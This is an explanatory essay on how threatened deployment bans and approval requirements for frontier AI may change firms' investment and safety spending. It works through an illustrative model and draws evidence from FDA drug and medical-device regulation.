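# How credible threats of deployment bans change frontier AI investment and safety spending

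## What a threatened ban is and how it enters an investment decision

A deployment ban is a legal prohibition on releasing, selling or giving access to a product, whether or not developing it stays legal. Governments have banned chemicals, genetically modified crops and cosmetics in this way, and have sometimes only threatened to. A threat alone can change what a firm spends today, because the firm pays for research years before it has anything to sell and has to guess what the law will allow by then. Such threats became an issue for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them) in 2026, because members of the US Congress proposed laws that would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market.

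### Bans, approval barriers and threats

The frontier moves as the technology improves, so a law needs a fixed threshold. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses computing power. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. To deploy such a model means to make it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that uses its model only in-house has therefore not deployed it, so a ban that borrowed this definition of deployment would still let the company train the model and use it for its own research.

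An approval barrier prevents a product's release until a regulator has reviewed and accepted it, as happens with medicines. American frontier AI came close to this in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, at the government's request, opened its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. It launched them broadly after the Trump administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes this sequence as formalising government approval for frontier releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would write such a system into law. The laws states have already passed are much milder. Those of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

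A threat is credible to the extent that firms expect the government to carry it out. It is conditional if a firm can avoid the ban by meeting a stated safety condition, and unconditional if the ban applies whatever the firm does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, is roughly conditional. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A severe threat may not be credible. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence is about as severe as a proposal can be, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), which surveyed it and two other AI bills in September, reported that senators expected none of them to move. A developer who read that had little reason to change its budget.

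### Volume, direction and location

A threatened ban can change how much firms invest in research and development (volume), which kinds of product or knowledge they invest in (direction), and which country they invest in (location).

Volume depends on what a firm expects to earn. MIT Sloan reports an estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen that regulation acts like a tax of about 2.5% on profit and lowers total innovation by around 5.4%. They also found that firms innovate more as their market grows, because they can spread the cost of research over more sales. A ban removes the entire market, so it would probably lower volume too, though a percentage estimated in one industry may not apply to another. In a 2025 review of how drug research responds to lower prices, the USC Schaeffer Center warned that the response varies with the time horizon, the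 size of the price change and the number of patients.

The direction of firms' response is harder to predict. In *Regulation and Innovation*, Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah distinguish compliance innovation, in which firms develop something new to meet a rule, from circumventive innovation, in which they look for a way around it. They associate the first with broad rules and the second with narrow ones. Scholars also disagree about the effect of prohibitions, according to *Regulation and Innovation Revisited*. Some argue that prohibitions reduce innovation by shrinking the stock of components a firm can use, while others argue that they may increase it by pushing firms to look for new components. Both views could be right about different firms.

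Whether a threatened ban leads a firm to relocate depends largely on what the law forbids. A ban on selling a product in one country covers imports as well as domestic products, so a firm that wants to sell there gains nothing by moving its laboratory. A firm has a reason to leave if the law bans development or binds only domestic firms.

### A simple model

Suppose a product is worth *V* to a firm if the firm may release it. The firm can spend an amount *s* on safety, meaning money, staff and computing power that go into finding, preventing or containing harm instead of making the product more capable. Let *q(s)* be the chance that the product fails the government's condition, which falls as *s* rises, and let *c*, between 0 and 1, be how far the firm believes that the government would then carry out the ban. The believed chance of a ban is *c·q(s)*, and the firm picks *s* to make this as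 large as possible:

(1 − *c·q(s)*)·*V* − *s*

These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. Let *V* be $10 billion and *q(s)* = 0.4·e^(−2*s*), with *s* in billions of dollars. With no safety spending, the product has a 40% chance of failing, and each additional $0.35 billion or so of spending halves that chance.

If a firm fully believes the threat (*c* = 1), the first halving cuts its risk from 40% to 20%, which is worth $2 billion when $10 billion is at stake. The second halving is worth $1 billion and the third $0.5 billion. A fourth would be worth $0.25 billion, less than it costs, so the firm stops at three, having spent about $1.04 billion. Calculus gives the same answer, since the best *s* is ln(8*c*)/2 when that is positive and zero otherwise.

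If the firm thinks the threat has only a one-in-four chance of being real (*c* = 0.25), each halving is worth a quarter as much. Only the first is worth its cost, and spending falls to about $0.35 billion. At *c* = 0.125 or below, even the first dollar of safety spending returns no more than a dollar, so the firm spends nothing.

| Threat | Safety spending ($bn) | Chance of a ban as the firm sees it | Chance of a ban if the government is serious | Net value to the firm ($bn) |
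|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | – | 10.00 |
| Conditional, *c* = 0.125 | 0 | 5% | 40% | 9.50 |
| Conditional, *c* = 0.25 | 0.35 | 5% | 20% | 9.15 |
| Conditional, *c* = 1 | 1.04 | 5% | 5% | 8.46 |
| Unconditional, 40% | 0 | 40% | 40% | 6.00 |

The firm sees the same 5% risk of a ban in all three conditional cases, because it stops spending on safety when another dollar would reduce its expected loss from a ban by less than a dollar. The cases differ in how likely the firm is to be banned if the government enforces the condition. A doubtful threat costs the firm less than a credible one, but it leaves a product that is four to eight times as likely to fail the condition.

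The last column shows the most the firm would pay to develop the product, which determines the projects it drops. A $9 billion project goes ahead if there is no threat or if the firm considers the threat only 25% credible, but the firm drops it under a fully credible conditional threat. A $7 billion project goes ahead under that threat but not under the unconditional one. The conditional threat therefore stops projects that cost between $8.46 billion and $10 billion, which were barely worth doing, while the unconditional threat stops every project above $6 billion and produces no safety spending.

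This result depends heavily on *q(s)* falling as the firm spends more. If nobody knows how to meet the condition, or the regulator cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, *q* stays at 40% however much the firm spends. The firm then spends nothing, and the nominally conditional threat has the same effect as an unconditional one. Whether spending lowers *q* may be the most important question in the model for frontier AI, because methods for showing that a very capable AI system is safe are still immature.

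Safety spending also rises with the value of the product, but less than proportionally. A firm that fully believed the threat would spend about $2.19 billion on safety for a product worth $100 billion, roughly double what it would spend for one worth $10 billion. If the firm could still earn $4 billion from the banned $10 billion product by using it in-house or selling it in other countries, the ban would put only $6 billion at risk, and safety spending would fall from $1.04 billion to about $0.78 billion. This is one reason it matters whether a law counts internal use as deployment.

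The model has a single firm that takes *c* as given. An industry can sometimes lower *c* by holding back the investment that a rule requires, so that the regulator must relax the rule (regulatory hold-up). Rival developers also change *V*.

### Delay and the value of waiting

An approval requirement costs a firm money even if every product is approved. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $9.09 billion today. A one-year review therefore costs the firm $0.91 billion, nearly as much as the safety spending in the example above, and a six-month review costs about half that. For a product that rivals may overtake during the review, discounting is the smaller part of the loss.

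Uncertainty about the rule also adds to the cost of investing now, because the firm gives up what economists call the value of waiting. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building now yields $300, and under the usual textbook rule the firm would build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the investment is worth $386 today. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86. It has value because the firm can postpone the decision and cannot get its money back once it has built.

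The same arithmetic applies to a possible ban. Suppose a legislature will decide next year whether to ban the $10 billion product, with a 40% chance that it does, and development costs $5 billion. Starting now is worth $1 billion on average ($6 billion less $5 billion). Waiting for the vote and starting only if the ban fails is worth 0.6 × $5 billion ÷ 1.1, or about $2.7 billion. The firm therefore waits, even though starting now would be profitable on average. It would start now only if development cost less than $1.2 billion. Projects that cost between $6 billion and $10 billion, which are not worth starting now, could still go ahead the following year if the ban fails. An unresolved threat can therefore cut investment sharply at first, with much of it returning later, and an observer who looks only at the first year will mistake postponed investment for lost investment.

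In simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel found that under quite ordinary assumptions it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory at book length in *Investment under uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck concluded that stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives, but he conceded that the theory did not show how large these effects are in practice and that the empirical work had yet to be done.

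The effect may be weaker for frontier AI than for a factory, for two reasons. First, only part of the spending is irreversible. A firm can't recover the cost of a training run, but chips and data centres have other uses. Second, Pindyck notes that waiting loses its appeal when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. A developer who expects a rival to release first is in a similar position.

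### How studies measure innovation

The common measures of innovation capture different stages of it, and none captures the whole. R&D spending is an input that responds quickly and appears in firms' accounts, but it doesn't show what the money bought. Patents are closer to what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called invention, the first development of an idea. He separated invention from innovation, the idea's successful commercial use, and from diffusion, its wide adoption, a scheme that the technology think tank ITIF (2011) uses to sort the literature. Patent counts miss whatever firms keep secret. Product launches capture innovation in Schumpeter's sense but come years after the decision to invest. Field trials, which crop developers must run before they can sell a new variety, come between patents and product launches and show which projects firms are still pursuing.

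The choice between measuring launches and measuring R&D spending matters for a ban. A ban on release reduces launches to zero by definition, so that drop isn't evidence that firms stopped doing research. R&D spending can hold steady even if firms shift all of it from one kind of product to another.

### Expected rules and rules in force

To find out what a rule did, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. Difference-in-differences is the most common way to estimate this. It compares the change in a group that the rule affected with the change in a similar group that it did not:

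effect = (regulated firms after − regulated firms before) − (other firms after − other firms before)

The method assumes parallel trends, which *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains as the two groups moving in parallel if the rule had never come. It also needs a baseline period that the rule has not affected, but firms may respond to an expected rule before it starts. Suppose regulated firms launch 100 products a year until the government announces a rule, 90 in the year between the announcement and the start, and 88 a year once the rule is in force, while other firms launch 100 throughout. A researcher who uses the middle year as the baseline will find that the rule reduced launches by 2. The full reduction was 12, of which 10 came after the announcement but before the rule took effect. The same calculation would overstate the effect if firms had rushed out 110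 products before the deadline, showing a reduction of 22.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming "no anticipation". Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that the usual formula, read literally, rules out only effects of the future on the past, which are impossible anyway. Researchers actually worry about the effect of the decision to adopt a policy, as distinct from the policy itself. For example, when Pennsylvania applied to expand Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, insurers appear to have changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the application. The paper also notes that a government may announce a policy and never implement it.

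Newer methods relax the assumption but don't remove the difficulty. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) allows for a gap that opens before a rule starts to come from anticipation, two groups that were already diverging, or both. *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) limits the early response to a discounted fraction of the rule's eventual effect. That limit is reasonable for a law with a fixed starting date but fits a threat badly, because a threat that never becomes law has no eventual effect to take a fraction of, and a conditional threat may have its full effect before the deadline. If every firm meets the condition by then, the ban changes nothing when it starts.

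The best-known attempt to measure a pure threat concerns price controls, not a ban. President Clinton's Health Security Act of 1993 would have limited the prices of new breakthrough drugs, and Congress never passed it. Golec, Hegde and Vernon (2005), in *Pharmaceutical Stock Price Reactions to Price Constraint Threats and Firm-Level R&D Spending*, used share prices to gauge how seriously investors took it. For 111 drug and biotechnology firms they measured how far each share price moved around news of the plan, beyond what the general market explained. They then predicted each firm's R&D from its sales, assets and cash, and checked whether the firms whose shares had fallen furthest went on to spend less than predicted. They did, and the authors put the shortfall at 5.3% of R&D in 1994, or about $1.02 billion in 2004 dollars. (The abstract of the same paper gives $1.6 billion; the journal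 version, Golec, Hegde and Vernon (2010), in *Pharmaceutical R&D Spending and Threats of Price Regulation*, settled on about $1 billion.)

This is decent evidence that a threat alone can reduce research, but the estimate is indirect. The shortfall comes from comparing firms with one another, even though average R&D across the whole sample was above the predicted level in 1994 and 1995. AstraZeneca, a drug company, helped pay for the study. Other economists had argued that the act would mostly have moved profits from drug firms to patients, with little effect on research.

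The episode also shows why a threat is hard to date. The firms' shares lost about 45% relative to the market around eleven pieces of news about the plan, but 62% over the full 21 months. The difference may have arisen because word of the plan's prospects leaked out gradually, or for some other reason. Meanwhile, 21 large firms pledged to keep their price rises below inflation, hoping to persuade Congress that it did not need the law. They were treating the threat as conditional and trying to meet the condition, a response that a study of enforced price controls would miss.

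Researchers also cannot see how strongly a firm believes the threat. In the model above, a firm that spends little on safety may doubt the threat (a low *c*) or may believe it but have little to lose (a low *V*). Its spending looks the same in both cases, though a government would need to respond to them quite differently.

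## Approval rules for medicines and medical devices in the United States

Since 1938, companies have had to submit new medicines to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them in the United States. Congress made FDA approval much harder to get in 1962, and economists have argued ever since about how many new drugs this prevented. The FDA also reviews medical devices, but it has often moved whole types of device to lighter review. Medicines and devices probably provide the best evidence of how firms invest when they need approval to sell a product, although nearly all of it concerns rules already in force.

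### What Congress added in 1962

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a review of safety only. If the FDA did not reject a drug within sixty days, the manufacturer could start selling it. Congress tightened the law with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in several countries.

*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes how the amendments changed drug approval. Firms now had to give the FDA scientific evidence that a drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe. Before testing a drug on people, they had to submit the results of animal tests and a plan for the human trials. The FDA also gained discretion over clinical research and control of advertising claims. Congress in effect repealed the sixty-day rule, which had let a drug onto the market if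 the FDA did nothing, so inaction now kept a drug off the market. Reviews averaged seven months before the amendments and, on admittedly rough figures, 27 months from 1967.

The rule on human trials applied to development, so it went further than a barrier to sale. A firm had to go through the FDA to test a compound on Americans even if it planned to sell the drug only abroad.

### Peltzman's estimate

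The number of new drugs introduced fell almost at once. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs whose active compound had never been marketed before) in the United States in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71.

The best-known estimate of the law's part in this comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He assumed that new drugs follow demand with a lag, and predicted their number from measures such as the number of prescriptions outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. He fitted the equation to the years 1948–62, then ran it forward to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that the prediction was 41 a year, about as many as the industry had introduced annually in the 1950s, and the actual number was 16. Peltzman attributed the whole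 gap, about 60% of the predicted number, to the amendments.

Congress intended to keep out useless drugs, so a fall in the number of new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman therefore examined ratings of new drugs by hospitals, panels that advised state welfare agencies, and the American Medical Association. Less than a tenth of new drugs were rated ineffective, both before and after 1962. The medical association rated more drugs ineffective before 1963, and those drugs lost market share after launch. But drugs rated ineffective took a slightly larger share of drug sales after the law than before it, and new drugs as a group kept their sales no better once the FDA was certifying that they worked.

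Peltzman then compared the small amount consumers saved on useless drugs with the value of the useful drugs that never reached the market. He concluded that the net loss to consumers was about the same as from a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

That figure depends on Peltzman's prediction of 41 new drugs a year without the 1962 law. His equation contains only demand, as Grabowski and colleagues pointed out, so his estimate of the law's effect includes anything else that made drugs harder to discover after 1962.

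### Rival explanations and the British comparison

The FDA first replied that the decline in new drugs was an illusion, because the number of truly important ones had held steady for 22 years. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, also argued that drug research was running out of easy discoveries, and pointed out that new drugs were becoming rarer in England, France and Germany too. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug firms so badly that fewer adventurous drugs would have gone into testing even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Others thought that better toxicology would have made testing more expensive even without the law.

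The first of these explanations, that the law removed only worthless drugs, is the weakest. Most academic lists of important drugs also show a decline. If only worthless drugs had disappeared, new drugs would have kept most of their sales, but their share of the prescription market fell from 20% for those launched in 1957–61 to 5.5% for those launched in 1967–71. The average new drug's annual sales rose from $1.7 million to $3.2 million, so the missing drugs may have been smaller sellers, though market growth accounts for some of that increase.

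The claim that discoveries were running out is harder to test. In 1972, Martin Baily added the average number of new drugs in earlier years to a model of drug output as a measure of this depletion. He found that both regulation and depletion affected output, and that regulation had more than tripled the cost of a new drug. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the depletion measure lost nearly all its explanatory power.

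One study compared the United States with Britain. British firms drew on the same science and toxicology, and thalidomide had harmed British patients directly. But Britain, which introduced a safety review in 1963, did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. For each country, the study divided the number of new drugs that the country's own industry had discovered and launched there by the industry's research spending about five years earlier.

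| Period | New drugs per $1 million of research, United States | New drugs per $1 million of research, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell by a factor of about six in the United States and about three in Britain. If the British decline reflects the causes common to both countries, the American law accounts for the remaining factor of two. Productivity then fell faster in Britain than in the United States in the early 1970s, just as Britain began to require proof of efficacy, which also fits the explanation that regulation lowered productivity.

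The regression behind Grabowski and colleagues' main estimate works in the same way. British productivity fell by about 15% a year in the 1960s. The regression assumes that American productivity would have fallen at that rate without the amendments, and measures how much further it dropped from 1962. The extra drop was 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, which means that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions used the FDA's review time instead of a before-and-after switch, or allowed for the growing time that drugs spent in development, and the lowest estimate was about 1.8. Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the law had probably at least doubled the cost, which is a little stronger than their range supports. The law accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost, but they could not say which other factors caused the rest.

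Most of their assumptions make the law look less harmful than it was. They attributed none of the British decline to regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963 and British firms also developed drugs for the American market. The weakness is that the British figures from before the law cover only 1960 and 1961, which would skew the comparison if those years were unusual.

Peltzman also found that the number of new drugs in America fell by 54% relative to Britain. Roughly doubling the cost of developing a drug means 44–57% fewer drugs for the same research budget. These figures measure different things, but they are close enough to Peltzman's 60% to suggest that leaving out supply did not badly distort his estimate. The law probably cut the flow of new drugs by about half.

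### Research spending, and where the work went

Firms' research spending rose severalfold while drug launches fell, partly because each drug now needed much more testing. One industry estimate put the cost of developing a new drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. About one in three drugs that entered human trials in the 1950s reached the market, compared with fewer than one in ten by the 1970s.

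The decline was also too fast for reduced research to explain the first missing drugs. A drug launched in 1963 had typically been in development for more than four years, so its maker had begun work and spent much of the money under the old rules. Longer reviews might explain a temporary gap in launches, but a backlog would have cleared by 1967–70, when Peltzman still counted only 15 new drugs a year, compared with 17 in 1963–66 and 44 in 1959–62.

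It is less clear whether the barrier eventually reduced research. Grabowski and colleagues' estimates of its effect on spending mostly had the expected sign but were not statistically significant. They also cited David Schwartzman's estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research had dropped from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs launched in 1966–72. If that is right, much of the cut in spending was still to come when they wrote. The extra trials that the law clearly brought about are the closest equivalent to safety spending in this case, but none of these estimates separates their cost from other research spending.

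American drug companies did move some of their work abroad. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, tracked drugs from American laboratories that went on sale in Britain. In 1960–62, 38 of 57 such drugs reached American patients first. In 1972–74, only 8 of 28 did, while 6 reached the United States later and 12 had not yet arrived. Before 1966, the 15 large firms that did 80% of American drug research ran virtually all their first human tests in the United States, but by 1974 they ran about half of them abroad.

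One would expect a law that regulated trials as well as sales to push some testing abroad. The FDA historically refused to accept foreign trial results, so a firm had to repeat its trials in the United States before it could sell there. But because few compounds survived testing, a firm could screen them abroad and repeat the trials only for the survivors. American law also prohibited the export of drugs that the FDA had not yet cleared, which gave firms a reason to build factories overseas. Most research spending stayed in the United States, however. Foreign spending was 15.4% of the total in 1974, though that share had doubled within a few years.

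Large firms with foreign subsidiaries were best placed to do all this. The number of firms launching at least one new drug fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71. The four largest firms' share of new-drug sales rose from 24% to almost 49%, although their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%. An industry that loses half its innovators may still do plenty of research, but its regulator then deals with fewer, larger firms.

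### Devices that the FDA moved to lighter review

The evidence on devices is newer than the evidence on drugs and allows a better comparison. In 1962 a single law changed the rules for every drug at once, so economists had to look abroad for a comparison. The FDA assigns each type of medical device to one of three classes, and it sometimes moves a type down a class while leaving similar types where they are, which gives researchers a comparison within the United States.

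Makers of Class III devices, which are high-risk, usually need clinical evidence before they can sell them. Makers of Class II devices typically have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class I devices, such as hospital beds, mostly require the firm to register its facility. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, the average self-reported cost of getting a device through the FDA was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

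Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, and a larger group that it moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. He compared each with three sets of device types that the FDA did not reclassify over the same period: those with similar numbers of patents and products before the move, those that treat similar conditions, and those that the agency reclassified later. He ran a separate difference-in-differences comparison for each move, then pooled the results.

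The changes below are for a device type in a year, measured against the first of those sets, which Rogers prefers.

| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35 (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | – | – |
| New firms, from FDA submissions | 0.07 | +0.42 | – | – |
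| New firms, from patents | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |
| Price of procedures that use the device | $1,653 | no clear change | $147 | −27% |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |

Moving a device type out of Class III raised patents by about 140% and new devices by about 315%. Later patents cited the new patents more often, and investors valued them more highly. Rogers accurately reports a 600% rise in new firms, but from a very low base. A new firm entered a typical Class III device type about once in fourteen years, and about once in two years after the type was moved.

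New devices appeared immediately, while patents rose gradually. Rogers thinks firms had finished products, either unreleased or already on sale in Europe, that they had not considered worth putting through a full American review. The 1962 drug law had the opposite effect, stranding products that were nearly ready. In both cases, the supply of existing products changed quickly, while research took years to adjust.

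Submissions rose by roughly 850% among firms with little FDA experience, compared with about 50% among the most experienced, and patents rose most among the smallest firms. Review seems to act partly as a fixed cost that incumbents have already paid, which fits the concentration that Grabowski and Vernon saw among drug makers.

The results on price are less certain. Rogers reports that prices fell 32% after a move to Class I, but that is a logarithmic figure, equivalent to a fall of about 27%. It is based on the 15 device types that he could link to procedures in insurance claims using a language model. When he used links made by human medical coders, which covered 48 types, the fall was about 13%.

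Rogers's safety findings matter most for the argument. He concludes that severe adverse events do not increase, which holds for moves from Class II to Class I, where hospitalisations fell. Device types averaged only 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year before the move, so the estimated fall of 1.77 must reflect growth in the comparison group that the moved types did not have. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than he would otherwise have expected.

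The summary is too generous about moves out of Class III. Hospitalisations rose by about three a year in Rogers's preferred comparison, and by similar amounts in the other two, where the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. Reported deaths also rose, with weaker statistical support. Some of these increases must reflect more patients using more devices. Rogers could not adjust for use because insurance claims covered only three of the 12 device types, so it is unclear from this study whether the devices became riskier for each patient.

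Rogers argues that some medical devices became safer after the FDA stopped reviewing them because their makers became easier to sue. In the 1990s, a manufacturer of Class II devices that had complied with FDA rules could often use that as a defence when injured patients sued, but a manufacturer of Class I devices could not. Moving a device to Class I therefore ended FDA review and exposed the firm to damages. Large firms, which had assets to lose, became more than 150% more likely to patent safety features. Small firms responded less, since bankruptcy limits how much they can lose to a large award. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost the legal defence, and safety did not improve. This is decent evidence that the prospect of paying damages caused the earlier improvement. The prospect of a lawsuit is a kind of conditional threat when a firm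 can avoid the lawsuit by making a safer product.

All of these devices were established products, and Rogers says his estimates apply to improvements in existing technology. The FDA also chose them because their records looked good. He finds that the older a device type was when the FDA relaxed its review, the better the effect on safety, with the break-even point at about 30 years on the market for moves out of Class III and 63 years for moves out of Class II. For moves out of Class III, patents increased most among young device types, where lighter review also did the most harm to safety. Frontier AI models are far younger than either threshold, so Rogers's evidence that lighter review can improve safety has little bearing on them.

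### The first device of its kind

A frontier developer is usually asking for approval of something that no regulator has seen before. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern studied medical devices in the same position. She found that the first device in a new category spent 34% longer in review than those that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies around 28 months for the first device and 21 for a later one. Stern estimates that the extra delay costs upwards of 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, that regulation favoured early entrants.

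Stern found that longer approval times had little to do with how new the technology was. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998 it put some modified versions into a new product category, and these still took longer to approve, although the agency had been assessing defibrillators for years.

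According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the FDA did not know how to weigh the different kinds of study that firms submitted, and firms did not know which data to collect. Once the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would be judged, reviews of later devices were about 40%, or 6.1 months, shorter. That estimate is based on guidance for nine device types. The FDA may have written the guidance when it was already getting better at reviewing those devices, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

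A pioneer therefore pays to find out what the regulator requires, and its competitors learn it for free. Small firms seem to respond by letting others go first. In an early version of the study, Stern (2014) found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This is a form of the value of waiting in which the firm waits for a rival to go first. Published guidance weakens the incentive to wait, and it probably costs a government much less than speeding up every review.

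### Rules in force and rules that firms expect

These studies establish fairly well that an approval barrier reduces the number of new products, favours large and experienced firms, and moves early testing and first launches to places with lighter rules. They are much less useful for judging the effects of threats. A drug company in 1965 faced an existing law and had no doubt that the FDA would enforce it, whereas an AI developer has to guess whether Congress will pass the approval bills now before it.

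Peltzman and Grabowski et al. counted drug launches, so they could not have identified any early response to the threat of a tougher law. A firm that cut research in 1961 because it feared such a law would have launched fewer drugs only some years later, when the law was in force. The studies' estimates would combine that response with the effects of the law itself.

Rogers comes closer to measuring how firms respond to an expected rule change. The FDA usually announced a move out of Class III two years before it took effect and a move out of Class II one year before. He counted patents from the announcement, because inventors could respond to it, and new devices from the date of the change, because firms could not apply under the lighter rules until then. His patent figures therefore include research that firms began after the announcement but before the rules changed. Before the announcements,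 patents in these device types moved in line with the comparison groups, so firms do not seem to have seen the changes coming. He left out cases in which manufacturers had asked the FDA for the change. In those cases patents jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run effect was more than twice as large. Manufacturers probably petition when they have something ready to sell, so expectations don't explain the whole difference, but it does suggest that firms act on a rule change before it happens.

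There is also evidence that regulation affects which drugs firms develop. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, analysed review times for drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005. They found that manufacturers were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where they could expect a slow review, a decision made years before any delay occurred. But these firms knew that their drugs would be reviewed and were uncertain only about how long it would take, so the Clinton health plan remains a better guide to how firms respond to a rule that may never be adopted.

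### Approval as a source of trust

Approval imposes costs on firms, but the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued for many years that it also creates the market it regulates. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) models a firm that runs experiments on its product and decides whether to submit it to a regulator, which approves or rejects it based on the results. Buyers know that approved products have been through this process, which narrows the range of quality and leaves fewer bad products. This alone can make them buy more, even if they aren't risk-averse.

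A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose half of all new products are worth $100 to a buyer and the other half do $60 worth of harm, and nobody can tell them apart. The average product is worth $20, so at a price of $30 nobody buys, and the makers of good products earn nothing. Now suppose a regulator's trials keep out four-fifths of the harmful ones. The average product left on the market is worth about $73, and everybody buys. In the previous section's model, the approval rule has raised *V*, the value of being allowed to sell, and with it the incentive to do research.

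Peltzman's results seem to contradict this, because he found few ineffective drugs on the market before 1962, and patients and doctors evidently bought new drugs in large numbers. But the FDA was already reviewing drugs for safety then, so he was comparing a moderate approval rule with a strict one. His results don't show what drug sales would look like with no approval rule. The disagreement depends on how quickly buyers find out for themselves whether a product works, and what they lose in the process.

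In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) tested the trust argument on medical devices. The FDA requires a high-risk device to be safe and effective, while private organisations in the European Union certified only its safety. The American drug laws of 1962 and 1938 differed in roughly the same way. Grennan and Town found signs that buyers learned something valuable from the stricter American testing. In their model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy that would maximise total benefit, and Europe would have gained from more testing. An earlier version of the paper put the possible European gain at 20% and found that without information from tests "risk shuts down the market". These conclusions depend on the model as well as the data. They concern high-risk devices, so they do not conflict with Rogers's finding that mature products need less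 review.

Americans often waited for new devices as a result. An opinion piece in Issues in Science and Technology, *Medical Devices*, complained that American manufacturers no longer brought their newest devices to American patients first, and that American researchers were left validating work that others had pioneered in Europe. Device makers were launching new products abroad first, as drug makers had done in the 1970s.

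People on both sides of the AI debate now use the FDA as an example. Carpenter took up the comparison in a 2024 paper with Ezell on an "FDA for AI". The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, considers "FDA for AI" too crude a formula but sees lessons in how the agency has adapted review before sale to a changing market. Its main lesson, in *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation*, is that the FDA made drug makers, which had been largely opaque, pay for research and documentation that improved everyone's understanding of how drugs work. AI Now argues that AI needs this even more, because the models are hard to interpret and the leading firms have reasons to avoid transparency. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, uses the FDA's oversight of medical devices to draw up recommendations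 for each layer of the AI supply chain. It leaves out international governance, the area where the drug record gives most cause for concern.

In May 2026, after the *New York Times* reported that President Trump was considering a government veto over new AI models, the Washington Examiner editorial *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) objected that the same approach had held back promising medicines at the FDA. Research by Peltzman and by Grabowski and colleagues supports the editorial's claim about medicines. Extending the argument to AI requires assuming that buyers would trust the models just as much without a review, or that their trust doesn't matter much.

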